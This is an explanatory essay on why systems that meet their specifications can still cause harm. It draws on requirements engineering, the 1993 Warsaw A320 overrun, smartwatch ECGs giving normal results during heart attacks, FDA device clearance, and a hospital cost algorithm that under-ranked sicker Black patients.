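# Why a system that works as intended can still be unsafe or insecure, in medicine and elsewhere

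## What "works as intended" means, and what safety and security add

In engineering, a system works as intended when it does what its designers specified. A *loss* is any outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, such as an injury, a delayed treatment or exposed medical records. *Safety* is freedom from losses that nobody intended, and *security* is protection against losses that an adversary tries to cause. Engineers treat both as separate from working as intended because a machine can follow its specification exactly and still injure somebody. Many of the older examples come from aviation and the railways. Newer ones come from medicine, because hospitals now use software to read heart tracings, rank patients for extra care and control pumps that deliver drugs.

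One good counterexample refutes the inference from "it works as intended" to "it is safe." But "works as intended" has at least four meanings, and a counterexample that works under one meaning may not work under another.

### Four meanings of one phrase

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), a draft textbook chapter on software engineering, uses the example of a door lock that opens when someone types a password. The lock meets its specification if it opens for every valid password and stays shut otherwise. It can meet its specification without doing what its designer wanted, for example if she meant the keypad to freeze after five wrong guesses but forgot to write that down. The lock is used as labelled if it is installed on the kind of door the maker sells it for. It achieves its purpose if people who aren't allowed in stay outside.

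Easterbrook moves the example of the lock from an office to a care home, where the residents cannot remember their passwords and so share them with one another. The keypad handles every password correctly, but anyone who asks for a password can get into the building.

For medical devices, the formal counterpart of the labelling question is *intended use*, which means the purpose, users and conditions for which the manufacturer offers the device. A device *malfunctions* only when it departs from its specified behaviour. This can happen during intended use, and a device used in other ways can still meet its specification.

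From here on, "works as intended" means that a system meets its specification, unless noted otherwise. The technical term for this is *functional correctness*. This meaning is narrow, but it is the one a manufacturer can test before a sale.

Even this narrow meaning is less clear for software that has learned its behaviour from data. The specification of a conventional program is a rule that determines the output for each input. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a cancer cell, so developers train a model instead. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of university course slides, acknowledge that with learned systems the specification itself becomes informal. In practice it tends to be a statistical claim, for instance that the model finds a stated share of cases in a stated population. A single wrong answer is then not a malfunction,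 as long as errors stay within the claimed rate.

A statistical claim can also be true but irrelevant. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) examines software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow samples. Doctors count these cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15 per cent of the cells in a sample. If the share is 5 per cent, a program that never reports a plasma cell is 95 per cent accurate but misses every patient. Gitau distinguishes several ways for such a system to be right, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others. The system can match the experts' labels (on which experts themselves differ), flag ambiguous cells as uncertain, score well on a measure that reflects the clinical stakes, or be part of a workflow where the pathologist still checks the result.

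### Specification, assumptions and requirement

The standard vocabulary for this comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, a 1997 paper by the computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they had cleared up what a requirement is. They concluded that requirements concern the world and never the machine.

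A *requirement*, R, is a statement of what must be true in the world once the system is in use. A *specification*, S, is a statement of what the system itself must do, given its inputs. The two differ because a machine has access to very little of the world. It can register a keypress but not whether the person at the keypad has any business in the building. To get from one to the other, engineers need *domain assumptions*, D: beliefs about the world, including its users and attackers, that link the specification to the requirement. In the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary drawn from the 1997 paper, requirements and specifications both express wishes, while domain assumptions are claims of fact. The relation between the three is

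S, D ⊢ R

The turnstile symbol ⊢ means "entails". In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E, for environment, where others write D. He insists on strict entailment, meaning that R must follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the world. Any fact the argument needs has to appear in D, where people can inspect it.

A railway crossing example, slightly expanded from the slides by Godfrey and colleagues, illustrates the relation. The requirement, R, is that the gate is down whenever a train is in the crossing. The specification is to start lowering the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away, and to keep it down until the train has passed. We assume that the gate takes 10 seconds to come down and that no train covers 200 metres in less than 10 seconds, so the top speed is 72 kilometres an hour. The gate is therefore down by the time the train arrives, and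 R follows.

If the railway buys faster trains, one travelling at 108 kilometres an hour will cover the 200 metres in under 7 seconds and enter the crossing while the gate is still moving. The controller does exactly what its specification requires, but R is not met because a domain assumption is false.

A system can also be unsafe when all its assumptions are true. Suppose the trains are still slow, but a car is on the tracks when the gate comes down. Godfrey and colleagues ask whether drivers and pedestrians have time to clear the crossing, and whether the gate will get in their way. The requirement, R, covered the gate and the train but not the car. The specification, the assumptions and the requirement can therefore all hold and a driver may still die, because R left out a loss that matters.

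If the entailment is valid, these are the only two routes to a loss while S holds. With S and D both true, R must be true, and then the loss has to be one that R does not exclude. (Engineers can of course also get the derivation wrong, so that S would not have secured R even in the world they imagined. That is a slip in reasoning, and a careful reader can catch it at a desk.)

Some assumptions are false from the start. Others hold in one place but not in another, like the assumption that people keep passwords to themselves. Jackson adds that D has to describe the world as it will be with the machine running in it, and the machine can change that world. He lists human habits and skills among the things whose response is notoriously hard to predict.

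### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The impact killed the instructor captain, who was in the right-hand seat, and carbon monoxide in the burning cabin killed a passenger. Another 51 people were seriously injured. These details are from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

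An A320 has three means of slowing down on the ground. Spoilers are panels on the wing that swing up, destroy the lift and press the aircraft onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Then there are the wheel brakes. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in flight, so the designers locked them until sensors showed that the aircraft was on the ground. The conditions were these:

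- The spoilers extended if the shock absorbers of both main landing legs were under compression, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than the equivalent of 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were under compression.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both legs had reached 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

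The crew had no way to override the lock on the spoilers and reversers, even in an emergency.

The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had given a wind from ahead and to the right. The pilots added about 20 knots to their speed as a margin and came down with the right wing low, a normal way to deal with a crosswind. By then the wind had swung round behind them. The commission reconstructed what followed from the flight recorder:

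| Seconds after first contact | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main leg touches down, at 170 knots over the ground |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose leg touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Reverser levers at full, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left main leg touches down and compresses |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully extended |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | End of runway, at 72 knots |
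| 34 | about 2,890 | Impact with the embankment |

For nine seconds and some 750 metres, the aircraft was on the runway but did not meet the conditions for having landed. Both conditions required weight on both landing gear legs, and the bank of the wings kept the left leg unloaded. The aircraft's speed also reduced the weight on its wheels. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two shock absorbers needed 6.3 tonnes each, or 12.6 in total. He estimated that even a level touchdown would have caused a delay of about four seconds. The alternative test for the spoilers, wheel speed, failed because of the water. On a flooded runway, a lightly loaded tyre can aquaplane, sliding on a film of water without spinning, and three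 of the four main tyres had little tread left. The wheel brakes also depended on spinning wheels, and they began to work only about four seconds after the left leg was down.

None of this was a malfunction. The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers were fully out two seconds after their condition came true. In the terms of the last section, S held. R was roughly that the pilots can use spoilers and reversers when the aircraft is on the runway, and only then. The false part was D, the belief that an aircraft on the runway soon has 6,300 kilograms on each main leg or, for the spoilers, two fast-spinning wheels. Godfrey and colleagues teach the accident with a simpler false assumption, that an aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning. (They also assume, without faulting it, that the sensors detect wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are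 turning.) Their version illustrates the point well but simplifies the aircraft. The A320's reversers depended on the shock absorbers alone, so wheels spinning freely would not have released them.

The Main Commission put "incorrect decisions and actions of the flight crew" ahead of the logic in its list of causes, and named the design of the aircraft and thin guidance in the operating manual as factors that affected those actions. The case against the crew is substantial. The cockpit display showed a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and the pilots remarked on the change of wind. They had switched off the weather radar. They crossed the start of the runway too fast, touched down late and carried on when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. The tower's wind data were also out of date, and Poland's official description of the airport did not include the embankment.

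Leyman built a model of the landing and changed one thing at a time. As flown, the aircraft would have needed 3,160 metres to stop, on a runway of 2,800. It would have needed 2,745 metres if the logic had required only one main leg and the nose leg to be on the ground, about 2,350 without aquaplaning, and 2,225 with the wings level and the speed and tailwind at the limits in Lufthansa's manual. By these estimates, any one of these changes would have let the aircraft stop on the runway, though the change in logic would have left a margin of only 55 metres. Leyman, who had earlier connections with Airbus and stresses his independence from it, thought it was not useful to single out one cause.

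That is enough for a counterexample to the claim that a system which meets its specification is safe. Meeting the specification need only have contributed to the loss. Leyman also quantified the bad assumption, calculating that the touchdown logic coped with approaches up to 23 knots faster than normal. Lufthansa allowed its pilots 20 extra knots in windshear, and Airbus allowed 15. Flight 2904 was about 29 knots fast at 50 feet above the runway.

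### Reliable and unsafe, unreliable and safe

*Reliability* is the probability that a system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues against engineers' long-held hope that making each part less likely to fail would make accidents rarer. She separates accidents in which a component fails from accidents that arise from interactions between components, which may all be working as specified. More reliable parts help prevent the first kind but not the second. The Warsaw accident closely fits her description of the second kind, because a perfectly reliable spoiler lock would have stayed shut for the same nine seconds.

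Leveson argues that software can be reliable and correct and still be unsafe in three ways. The engineers may specify behaviour that is dangerous in the wider system, they may leave out behaviour that safety requires, or the program may do something harmful in addition to what they specified. Her evidence includes a risk assessment of a missile defence system, which found so many ways an accidental launch could happen that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The scenarios were hypothetical and Leveson was reporting on her own method, but the length of the delay suggests that the problems were serious.

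The separation runs the other way too. Think of a town with frequent power cuts, where the traffic lights keep going out. Godfrey and colleagues describe a light with a back-up battery that flashes red in all directions when the mains supply fails. The junction becomes a four-way stop. Traffic crawls, but no driver gets a green light into the path of another. As a device for directing traffic the light is unreliable, and it is safe all the same, because its designers chose the state into which it fails. (The flashing is itself part of the specification. What keeps breaking down is the function for which the town bought the light.)

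Leveson also holds that increasing one property can reduce the other, and the Warsaw accident suggests how. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the lock. An override would have helped that crew, but it would also have let another crew deploy the spoilers in the air.

The argument has limits, and functional correctness is still worth having. Leveson herself notes that better parts improve safety in fairly simple electromechanical systems, where most accidents do begin with a broken part. Her claim that flawed requirements usually cause software accidents is a generalisation from long experience, and it doesn't rule out ordinary bugs. Jackson cites the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, as a case of fairly straightforward programming errors.

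Safety engineers look for hazards rather than failures. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, in unfavourable conditions, leads to a loss. An aircraft rolling at 160 knots with its spoilers locked is in a hazardous state whether or not anything has broken, even though on a long, dry runway it would probably stop without harm. Engineers use systematic hazard analysis to try to list such hazards before anyone gets hurt.

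Computer scientists use "safety" in yet another sense, which causes confusion. In the theory of programs, a *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens in a run, meaning one execution of the program. A liveness property is a statement that something good eventually happens. Jackson holds that a proper specification must come down to statements of these two kinds. The safety kind has the form "whenever c is true do not permit e to occur", where c depends only on what has passed between the machine and the world so far, and e is an event that the machine controls. Injury does not appear in this formula. The lock on the A320's reversers fits it: whenever either shock absorber is extended, do not permit the reversers to deploy. In Warsaw that safety property held throughout, and a mathematical proof of it beforehand would have been sound.

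### Accidents and adversaries

Security adds an *adversary*, someone who chooses inputs or observations in order to cause a loss. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent and illustrates the difference with a message. Alice sends Bob a text along with a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the text. If noise on the line garbles the text, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match, and Bob will notice. But if Eve intercepts the message, she can alter the text and attach the checksum of the altered version, so Bob's check succeeds. To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number computed from the text and a secret key that only she and Bob hold.

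The checksum routine performed correctly on both occasions. It protected Bob under the assumption that changes to the message are random, which holds for noise but not for Eve's changes. When there is an adversary, the domain assumptions have to hold for every move the adversary can make, so an assumption that is nearly always true may be useless. A flaw that ordinary traffic would trigger once in a billion messages barely affects a reliability figure, but an attacker who knows about it can trigger it every time.

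An adversary can breach security just by watching a system, without tampering with it. Some security properties concern what an observer could learn by comparing several runs of a program, so no single run is enough to show a breach.

A product can have either safety or security without the other. Lin and colleagues mention a medical AI system that protects its data well but gives biased results, and a self-driving car that drives well until someone takes control of it remotely. An attack can also cause a crash, so the two fields share many of the same losses even where they differ about causes. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that usage of the two terms is not settled. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for example, counts malicious use under safety.

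### Is a harmful system ever working as intended?

One might object that the A320 that ran off the runway in Warsaw was not working as intended, because nobody at Airbus intended that to happen. By the same reasoning, no system that hurts people works as intended, so an unsafe system that works as intended would be impossible by definition.

This is partly right, because safety can be written into the requirements, and designers who fail to do so have made a mistake. Jackson himself counts safety properties as requirements if they can be stated precisely in terms of the system's behaviour. He traces disasters with correct software to engineers failing to identify the true requirements, expressing them badly, or reasoning about them from a faulty picture of the world. Leveson's remedy is also to work on the requirements.

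But the objection holds only because it changes the meaning of "works as intended" from "meets its specification" to "achieves its purpose, with no unacceptable side effects". In the second sense, a system that works as intended is safe by definition. That doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand whether a system is safe, because they would have to establish its safety before they could say that it works as intended. Confusing the two senses is dangerous. A manufacturer's tests may show only that a device meets its specification, but a hospital may hear that the device works as intended, and its doctors may take this to mean that it will not harm their patients.

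Designers who include safety in R from the beginning must first know what to write. Easterbrook divides the checking of a system into four questions, which are whether the program satisfies its specification, whether the specification satisfies the requirements given the domain assumptions, whether we found all the relevant requirements, and whether we found all the relevant facts about the domain. He thinks a computer could conceivably answer the first question if the specification is precise enough. However, no computation will show that a list of requirements is complete. Someone has to think of possibilities such as Godfrey and colleagues' example of a flock of geese flying near a jet engine.

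Even a complete list of requirements would still depend on assumptions. The best requirement for the A320 is something like "spoilers and reversers are available at once on the ground and never in the air", and its designers may well have had that in mind. Stating it more firmly would not have increased the load on the left landing gear. The aircraft had no sensor that directly detected landing, only sensors for compression and wheel speed. Its design therefore relied on an assumption about how those readings related to being on the runway.

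Designers can make such beliefs less fragile. At a crossroads where the lights never show green to both roads, the requirement that cars do not collide still depends on drivers stopping at red. Godfrey and colleagues invite their students to remove that assumption, and suggest steel walls that pop up out of the road. Drivers would no longer have to obey the law, but the walls would have to rise on time and the power would have to stay on.

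## A heart monitor that reports a normal rhythm during a heart attack

Several companies sell watches and small phone-connected sensors that people can use to record their own heartbeat at home. Software checks whether the heart's rhythm is normal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has received reports of five people who got a normal result while having a heart attack. Such a result can be correct, because a heart attack does not always disturb the rhythm.

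### Rhythm and blood supply

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity. Each heartbeat begins with an electrical signal that spreads through the heart and makes the muscle contract, and electrodes on the skin pick up the changes in voltage. Doctors call each electrical view of the heart a lead, and a standard hospital ECG has twelve. According to *Recording of Bipolar Multichannel ECGs by a Smartwatch*, the Apple Watch records one lead, the voltage between the right index finger and the left wrist.

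One lead is enough to show when the heart beats. In *normal sinus rhythm*, each beat starts in the sinus node, the heart's natural pacemaker, and the beats are regular. Any disturbance of this pattern is an arrhythmia. Atrial fibrillation is a common arrhythmia in which the upper chambers quiver and the heart beats irregularly. Smartwatches are good at detecting it. *Are Wearable ECG Devices Ready for Hospital at Home Application?* describes a trial of three brands on 100 patients with a normal rhythm and 100 with atrial fibrillation, with a 12-lead ECG as the reference. All three brands detected atrial fibrillation in most of the patients who had it and raised few false alarms, though one did less well than the other two.

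During a heart attack, a blocked coronary artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood, and that muscle starts to die. The sinus node may still produce regular beats, so "normal sinus rhythm" can be an accurate description. But the shape of each beat on the tracing often changes, particularly in the *ST segment*, the stretch between the main spike and the wave that follows it. The change may appear in only some leads, depending on which part of the heart lacks blood.

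Wearing a smartwatch on the wrist is not enough to look for such changes. In *Multichannel Electrocardiograms Obtained by a Smartwatch for the Diagnosis of ST-Segment Changes*, researchers had to take the watch off and place it on the chest and abdomen to get the extra leads, and a cardiologist had to read the tracings. *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, a review, concludes that a single lead cannot locate the damage and that wearable ECGs are not an approved way to diagnose a heart attack. The FDA's *Diagnostic ECG Guidance (Including Non-Alarming ST Segment Measurement)* covers machines that measure the ST segment, which fall under a different regulation from over-the-counter rhythm software.

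The signal from a watch can still contain signs of heart trouble. *Feasibility and Reliability of SmartWatch to Obtain 3-Lead Electrocardiogram Recordings* describes an 80-year-old woman with chest pain whose hospital ECG and blood test for heart damage did not suggest a lack of blood supply to the heart. Recordings from her own watch, however, showed a change in the ST segment, and doctors who acted on them found a significant narrowing in the left main coronary artery. The doctors saw the change by reading the tracing themselves, which is a different task from classifying the rhythm.

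A normal rhythm is therefore weak evidence against a heart attack. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 people with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack, and that 8 of those 10 have a normal rhythm, as do 81 of the other 90. Then 8 of the 89 people with a normal result, or about 9 per cent, are having a heart attack. A user who takes the result as an all-clear lowers their estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to zero, when it should fall only to 9 per cent.

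### Five heart attacks

One of the five people had a complete blockage of the left anterior descending artery, which supplies the front of the heart. The device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", and the patient put off seeking emergency care. "It said nothing was wrong," the patient complained afterwards, adding that the delay had probably made the damage worse. Another user took a recording, got a normal result, and still called an ambulance two minutes later. Of the five, one delayed seeking care, one may have delayed, two did not, and it is unknown whether the fifth did.

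A team led by David Lyell and Farah Magrabi at Macquarie University in Australia collected these reports. The university's announcement of their work, *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, says "some" users delayed care because of the result, but the reports establish this for only one.

The manufacturer attributed the events to use error. It labeled the device as not intended to detect heart attacks and pointed out in one reply that an ECG taken during a heart attack can still show a normal sinus rhythm.

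The case fits the scheme of specification, assumptions and requirement. The specification, S, is roughly to display "normal sinus rhythm" when the recorded rhythm is normal. The requirement, R, is that the device does not keep anyone having a heart attack from getting help. Meeting S ensures R only if users take the result as a statement about rhythm alone, or at least disregard it when their chest hurts. This domain assumption was false for at least one user.

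The evidence that the delay did harm comes from the patient. Nobody has measured how much heart muscle the patient lost by waiting, and the researchers could not check the recording, so they had only the manufacturer's account that the output was correct. But the patient gave the result as the reason for waiting, and *Multichannel Electrocardiograms Obtained by a Smartwatch for the Diagnosis of ST-Segment Changes* points out that longer delays in treating heart attacks are associated with higher mortality.

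### What 266 reports contain

Lyell and Magrabi's team studied problems with machine-learning medical devices in use, drawing on MAUDE, the FDA's public database of problems with medical devices. The FDA does not record which devices use machine learning, so the team compiled a list of 508 candidates from earlier reviews and a radiology association's catalogue. They then searched for events reported between January 2015 and October 2021 and kept those where approval documents or marketing material confirmed that the device used machine learning. This left 266 events involving 25 devices. Two investigators independently classified each event by its consequences and main cause, and a third helped to settle disagreements.

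Wrong answers from an algorithm were the main cause of only 25 of the 266 events. In 82 per cent, the problem was acquiring the data, often because a machine broke down or moved when it shouldn't have. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 events.

Patients were harmed in 43 events, or 16 per cent. More than half of these exposed patients to extra X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. Another 66 per cent were hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances. Two reports described deaths. In one, a user had set up an ultrasound scanner with different settings from the manufacturer's, and the signs of a leaking heart valve did not show. The patient later died, though nobody knows how much the delay in treatment contributed.

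The team separated problems with devices from problems with their use. Of the 18 use problems, 11 were mistakes in operating the device, such as wrong settings or a badly positioned patient. In the other seven, including the five heart attacks, someone used a device for a purpose or in a way that its instructions ruled out. Harm occurred in 10 of the 18 use problems (56 per cent) and in 33 of the 248 device problems (13 per cent). Use problems were therefore 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95 per cent confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

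The rules on reporting affect both rates, so the difference between them doesn't mean that misusing a device is four times as dangerous as a malfunction. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report to the FDA when they suspect that a moderate- or high-risk device contributed to a death or injury. They must also report any malfunction that could have done so, even if it hurt nobody. They don't have to report cases where someone misreads a working device and comes to no harm. For example, a man who takes "normal sinus rhythm" to mean that he isn't having a heart attack, and who turns out to have had indigestion, has nothing to report and will probably never learn that he made a mistake.

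So the database includes many harmless malfunctions but few harmless misreadings. Reporters filed 238 of the 266 events as malfunctions. The team found 18 use problems, 10 of which led to harm. If use problems led to harm as seldom as device problems do, there would have been about 75 use problems in total. Just 57 unreported harmless ones, over nearly seven years and across all 25 devices, would therefore remove the difference in harm rates, and there were very likely more than that.

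Harmful misreadings can also go unreported. If a person trusts the result and dies at home, the family may not know that the device played any part. The database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can use it to calculate the risk per recording. Manufacturers, who have an interest in how an event is described, wrote 241 of the 266 reports. The five heart attacks establish that people can get a normal result during one, and in one case the person waited because of it, but how often this happens is unknown.

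### Use error or foreseeable misreading

Other manufacturers in the database responded much like the heart monitor's maker. One wrote that "the system and software functioned as designed" and classed the event as a use error. The maker of a radiotherapy planning system also said its device "functions as designed", but added that it would consider usability improvements to prevent similar errors.

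The manufacturers can reasonably argue that they sell these monitors for a limited purpose. The FDA defines over-the-counter ECG software as software that can help identify arrhythmias and is not intended to provide a diagnosis. Apple limits the purpose of its ECG app to telling atrial fibrillation from normal sinus rhythm, and tells users not to take clinical action on the result without consulting a professional. (The device in the heart-attack reports recorded two leads and was not necessarily Apple's.) No company can make a product that is safe for every purpose a customer might have, and a thermometer is not defective because it gives a normal reading for someone with a broken leg. Severe chest pain is a reason to call an ambulance whether or not the person owns a heart monitor. The same monitor may also help other people discover an arrhythmia that needs treatment.

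The FDA foresaw this misreading. Its *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), which wrote a September 2018 decision into regulation, lists among the software's risks that users may misinterpret the result or rely on it too much, leading to "failure to seek treatment despite acute symptoms". To reduce this risk, the FDA requires suitable labelling and *human factors testing*, in which people use the product while researchers watch for mistakes. The manufacturer must show that users can interpret the output correctly and understand when to seek medical care.

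The thermometer is also a poor comparison because nobody takes their temperature to find out about a leg, while someone with chest pain has good reason to use a device that checks the heart, and then reads the word "normal" on the screen. Users who reported heart attacks described the result as a "normal EKG" (another abbreviation for electrocardiogram) or as a sign that their hearts were fine. Most people who buy a watch don't have the medical knowledge to tell rhythm from blood supply, and a frightened person is unlikely to look for the instructions.

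Testing on users can reveal this sort of mistake, but small tests will miss many. Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA device reviews, describes the test of Apple's app as a study of 50 participants from three user groups. It covered whether they understood the output and its limits, and whether they failed to seek care when they needed it. Even if all 50 participants in a study like this make no mistake, the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, because at that rate about one such study in 20 would find no mistakes. The participants are also presumably not having chest pains during the test, so they may act differently from users who are.

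Stronger warnings could also do harm, because people sometimes see problems in ECGs that show none. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with pain in the left side of his chest who read too much into unremarkable smartwatch recordings, panicked and ended up in an emergency consultation. A screen that mentions heart attacks after every recording might lead more people like him to go to hospital.

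Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. The label defines the device's intended use, and a user who relied on the device to rule out a heart attack went beyond that use. But classing the event as a use error does not protect the next user, who will have the same symptoms and no more training. The manufacturer decides what appears next to the word "normal", so it can do more than any user to prevent a repetition.

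### What clearance by the FDA establishes

The FDA had allowed every device in the Macquarie study onto the market. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. By law, a new type of device starts in class III, the highest, however risky it is, and its maker must go through *premarket approval*, the most demanding procedure. Makers can avoid premarket approval in two main ways.

If a similar device is already legally on the market, the company can submit a *510(k)* notification and must show that its product is *substantially equivalent* to the earlier device, called the predicate. This means that the two have the same intended use, and that any differences in technology neither make the new one less safe or effective nor raise different questions about safety. If no predicate exists, the company can ask for a *De Novo* classification, in which the FDA assesses the new type of device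 and decides what controls it needs. The device can then serve as a predicate for others.

The FDA received Apple's De Novo request for its ECG app on 14 August 2018 and granted it four weeks later, placing the app in class II. A later version went through the 510(k) process, and the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database records that the agency found it substantially equivalent in October 2020.

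The legal standard for class II devices is a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, which limits what clearance can establish. The FDA requires the maker of over-the-counter ECG software to report how well the software detects arrhythmias, test it on recordings that experts have already classified, verify it and analyse its hazards. These requirements do not include testing it on people who are having heart attacks, because it is not intended to detect heart attacks. Only the labelling, and the testing of whether people understand it, protects users who are having a heart attack.

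Substantial equivalence is also a relative standard. A new device can reach the market by comparison with an older one that never had a rigorous clinical trial, and small increases in risk can add up from one generation to the next.

The published evidence is often thin. One group of researchers examined the FDA's public summaries for all 691 devices on the agency's list of AI products that it had cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Of these, 668 had come through the 510(k) route. Much of what a hospital might want to know was missing:

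| Information | Devices whose summary lacked it | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 496 | 71.8% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases detected) | 525 | 76.0% |
| Potential risks to health | 649 | 93.9% |
| Demographic make-up of the people studied | 660 | 95.5% |
| Outcomes for patients | 688 | 99.6% |

Only six devices had data from randomised trials. Thirty summaries listed user error among the risks, so the great majority did not mention the kind of mistake that the heart-monitor users made. Summaries from 2021 onwards gave measures of efficacy more often than earlier ones (36 per cent against 24) but gave safety assessment results less often (13 per cent against 37).

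When a public summary leaves out evidence, the company may still have given it to the FDA, but doctors and patients can't see it. The researchers also found adverse event reports for only 36 of the 691 devices. Some of the other 655 may be safe, but some may have few users, or users who never thought to file a report.

### Proposals in 2026

In February 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on how far a manufacturer can rely on a statement of intended use. The workshop was part of AI Airlock, the agency's programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI. Participants from industry, clinical practice, academia, patient groups and regulators discussed products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such products can easily go beyond the uses their makers have tested.

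The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought simple disclaimers do not protect patients well enough. They thought that what a product actually does, and the risks this creates, should decide whether it counts as a medical device, whatever its maker claims to intend. They also wanted manufacturers to build technical limits into products, such as answering only a fixed range of questions or urging users to see a professional when they enter something alarming. They thought manufacturers should watch customer reviews for signs of unintended use, since lay users may not notice when they have gone beyond what a product is for. The participants also asked the MHRA to explain to the public that a device's classification does not guarantee that it is safe.

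The participants recognized that their proposal could make regulated products so restrictive that people turn to general-purpose chatbots without such limits. The document records the participants' views, not MHRA policy. Applying it to a heart monitor takes some extrapolation, because rhythm software can't detect an alarming symptom unless it asks the user about chest pain.

In April 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their work, published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*. It asks manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and to test whether users understand the output and recognise its limits. It also says users should get information when and where they need it, on the screen itself if appropriate. For a heart monitor, this would favour a warning beside the result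 over one in the instructions. The draft also covers cybersecurity and refers readers to existing risk-management standards. It is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide how much of it to adopt.

The IMDRF also recommends that devices be monitored after release, and it distinguishes a model's technical performance from its effects in practice. For instance, if clinicians often override a system whose model is performing as expected, the manufacturer should find out why. The draft suggests monitoring generative AI for use beyond its intended purpose.

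Tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the heart monitor's problem. If the manufacturer was right about the five recordings, each would appear in the device's logs as a correctly classified normal rhythm. The company would have had to ask these users to learn that one of them had stayed at home, and the draft mentions interviews and surveys as ways to collect such information.

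## A hospital algorithm that predicts cost accurately and misses the sick

Patients with several chronic illnesses often need help coordinating their care. Many American hospitals therefore run *high-risk care management* programmes, which give such patients dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so places are scarce, and hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

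Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital could read the score correctly, as a forecast of cost, and still pass over people who needed help more than those it chose, whereas the heart monitor did harm only if its user misunderstood the result.

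### Why the software predicted cost

Once a year, the software took each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It used these to calculate a risk score, which was in effect a prediction of the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For each patient above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit.

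Nobody has a single precise measure of how much care a person needs. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker people cost more on average. The programme was also supposed to save money, and the most expensive patients seemed to offer the biggest savings. Predicting cost was normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they did this.

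The specification, S, was to predict next year's costs. The requirement, R, was to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. The argument that meeting S would satisfy R relied on two domain assumptions: that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and that patients with equal needs cost about the same.

### Two patients and a threshold

Suppose Anna and Beth have the same five chronic illnesses, equally severe. Anna sees her specialists regularly, and her care last year cost $32,000. Beth has the same insurance, but she works shifts, lives far from the hospital and misses appointments, so her care cost $30,200. The software predicts that each woman's care will cost the same in the coming year as it did last year. Nothing changes for either of them, and both predictions are exactly right.

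If the 97th percentile is at $31,000, the hospital puts Anna forward for the programme automatically. Beth's doctor gets a message about her, as doctors do for every patient between the two thresholds, and she joins only if the doctor acts on it. Beth would have to get sicker to qualify automatically. If a sixth illness added $1,800 to her bills, her score would match that of Anna, who has five.

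These figures are invented, but the $1,800 gap is close to a real one. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the team compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit with people getting treatment late.

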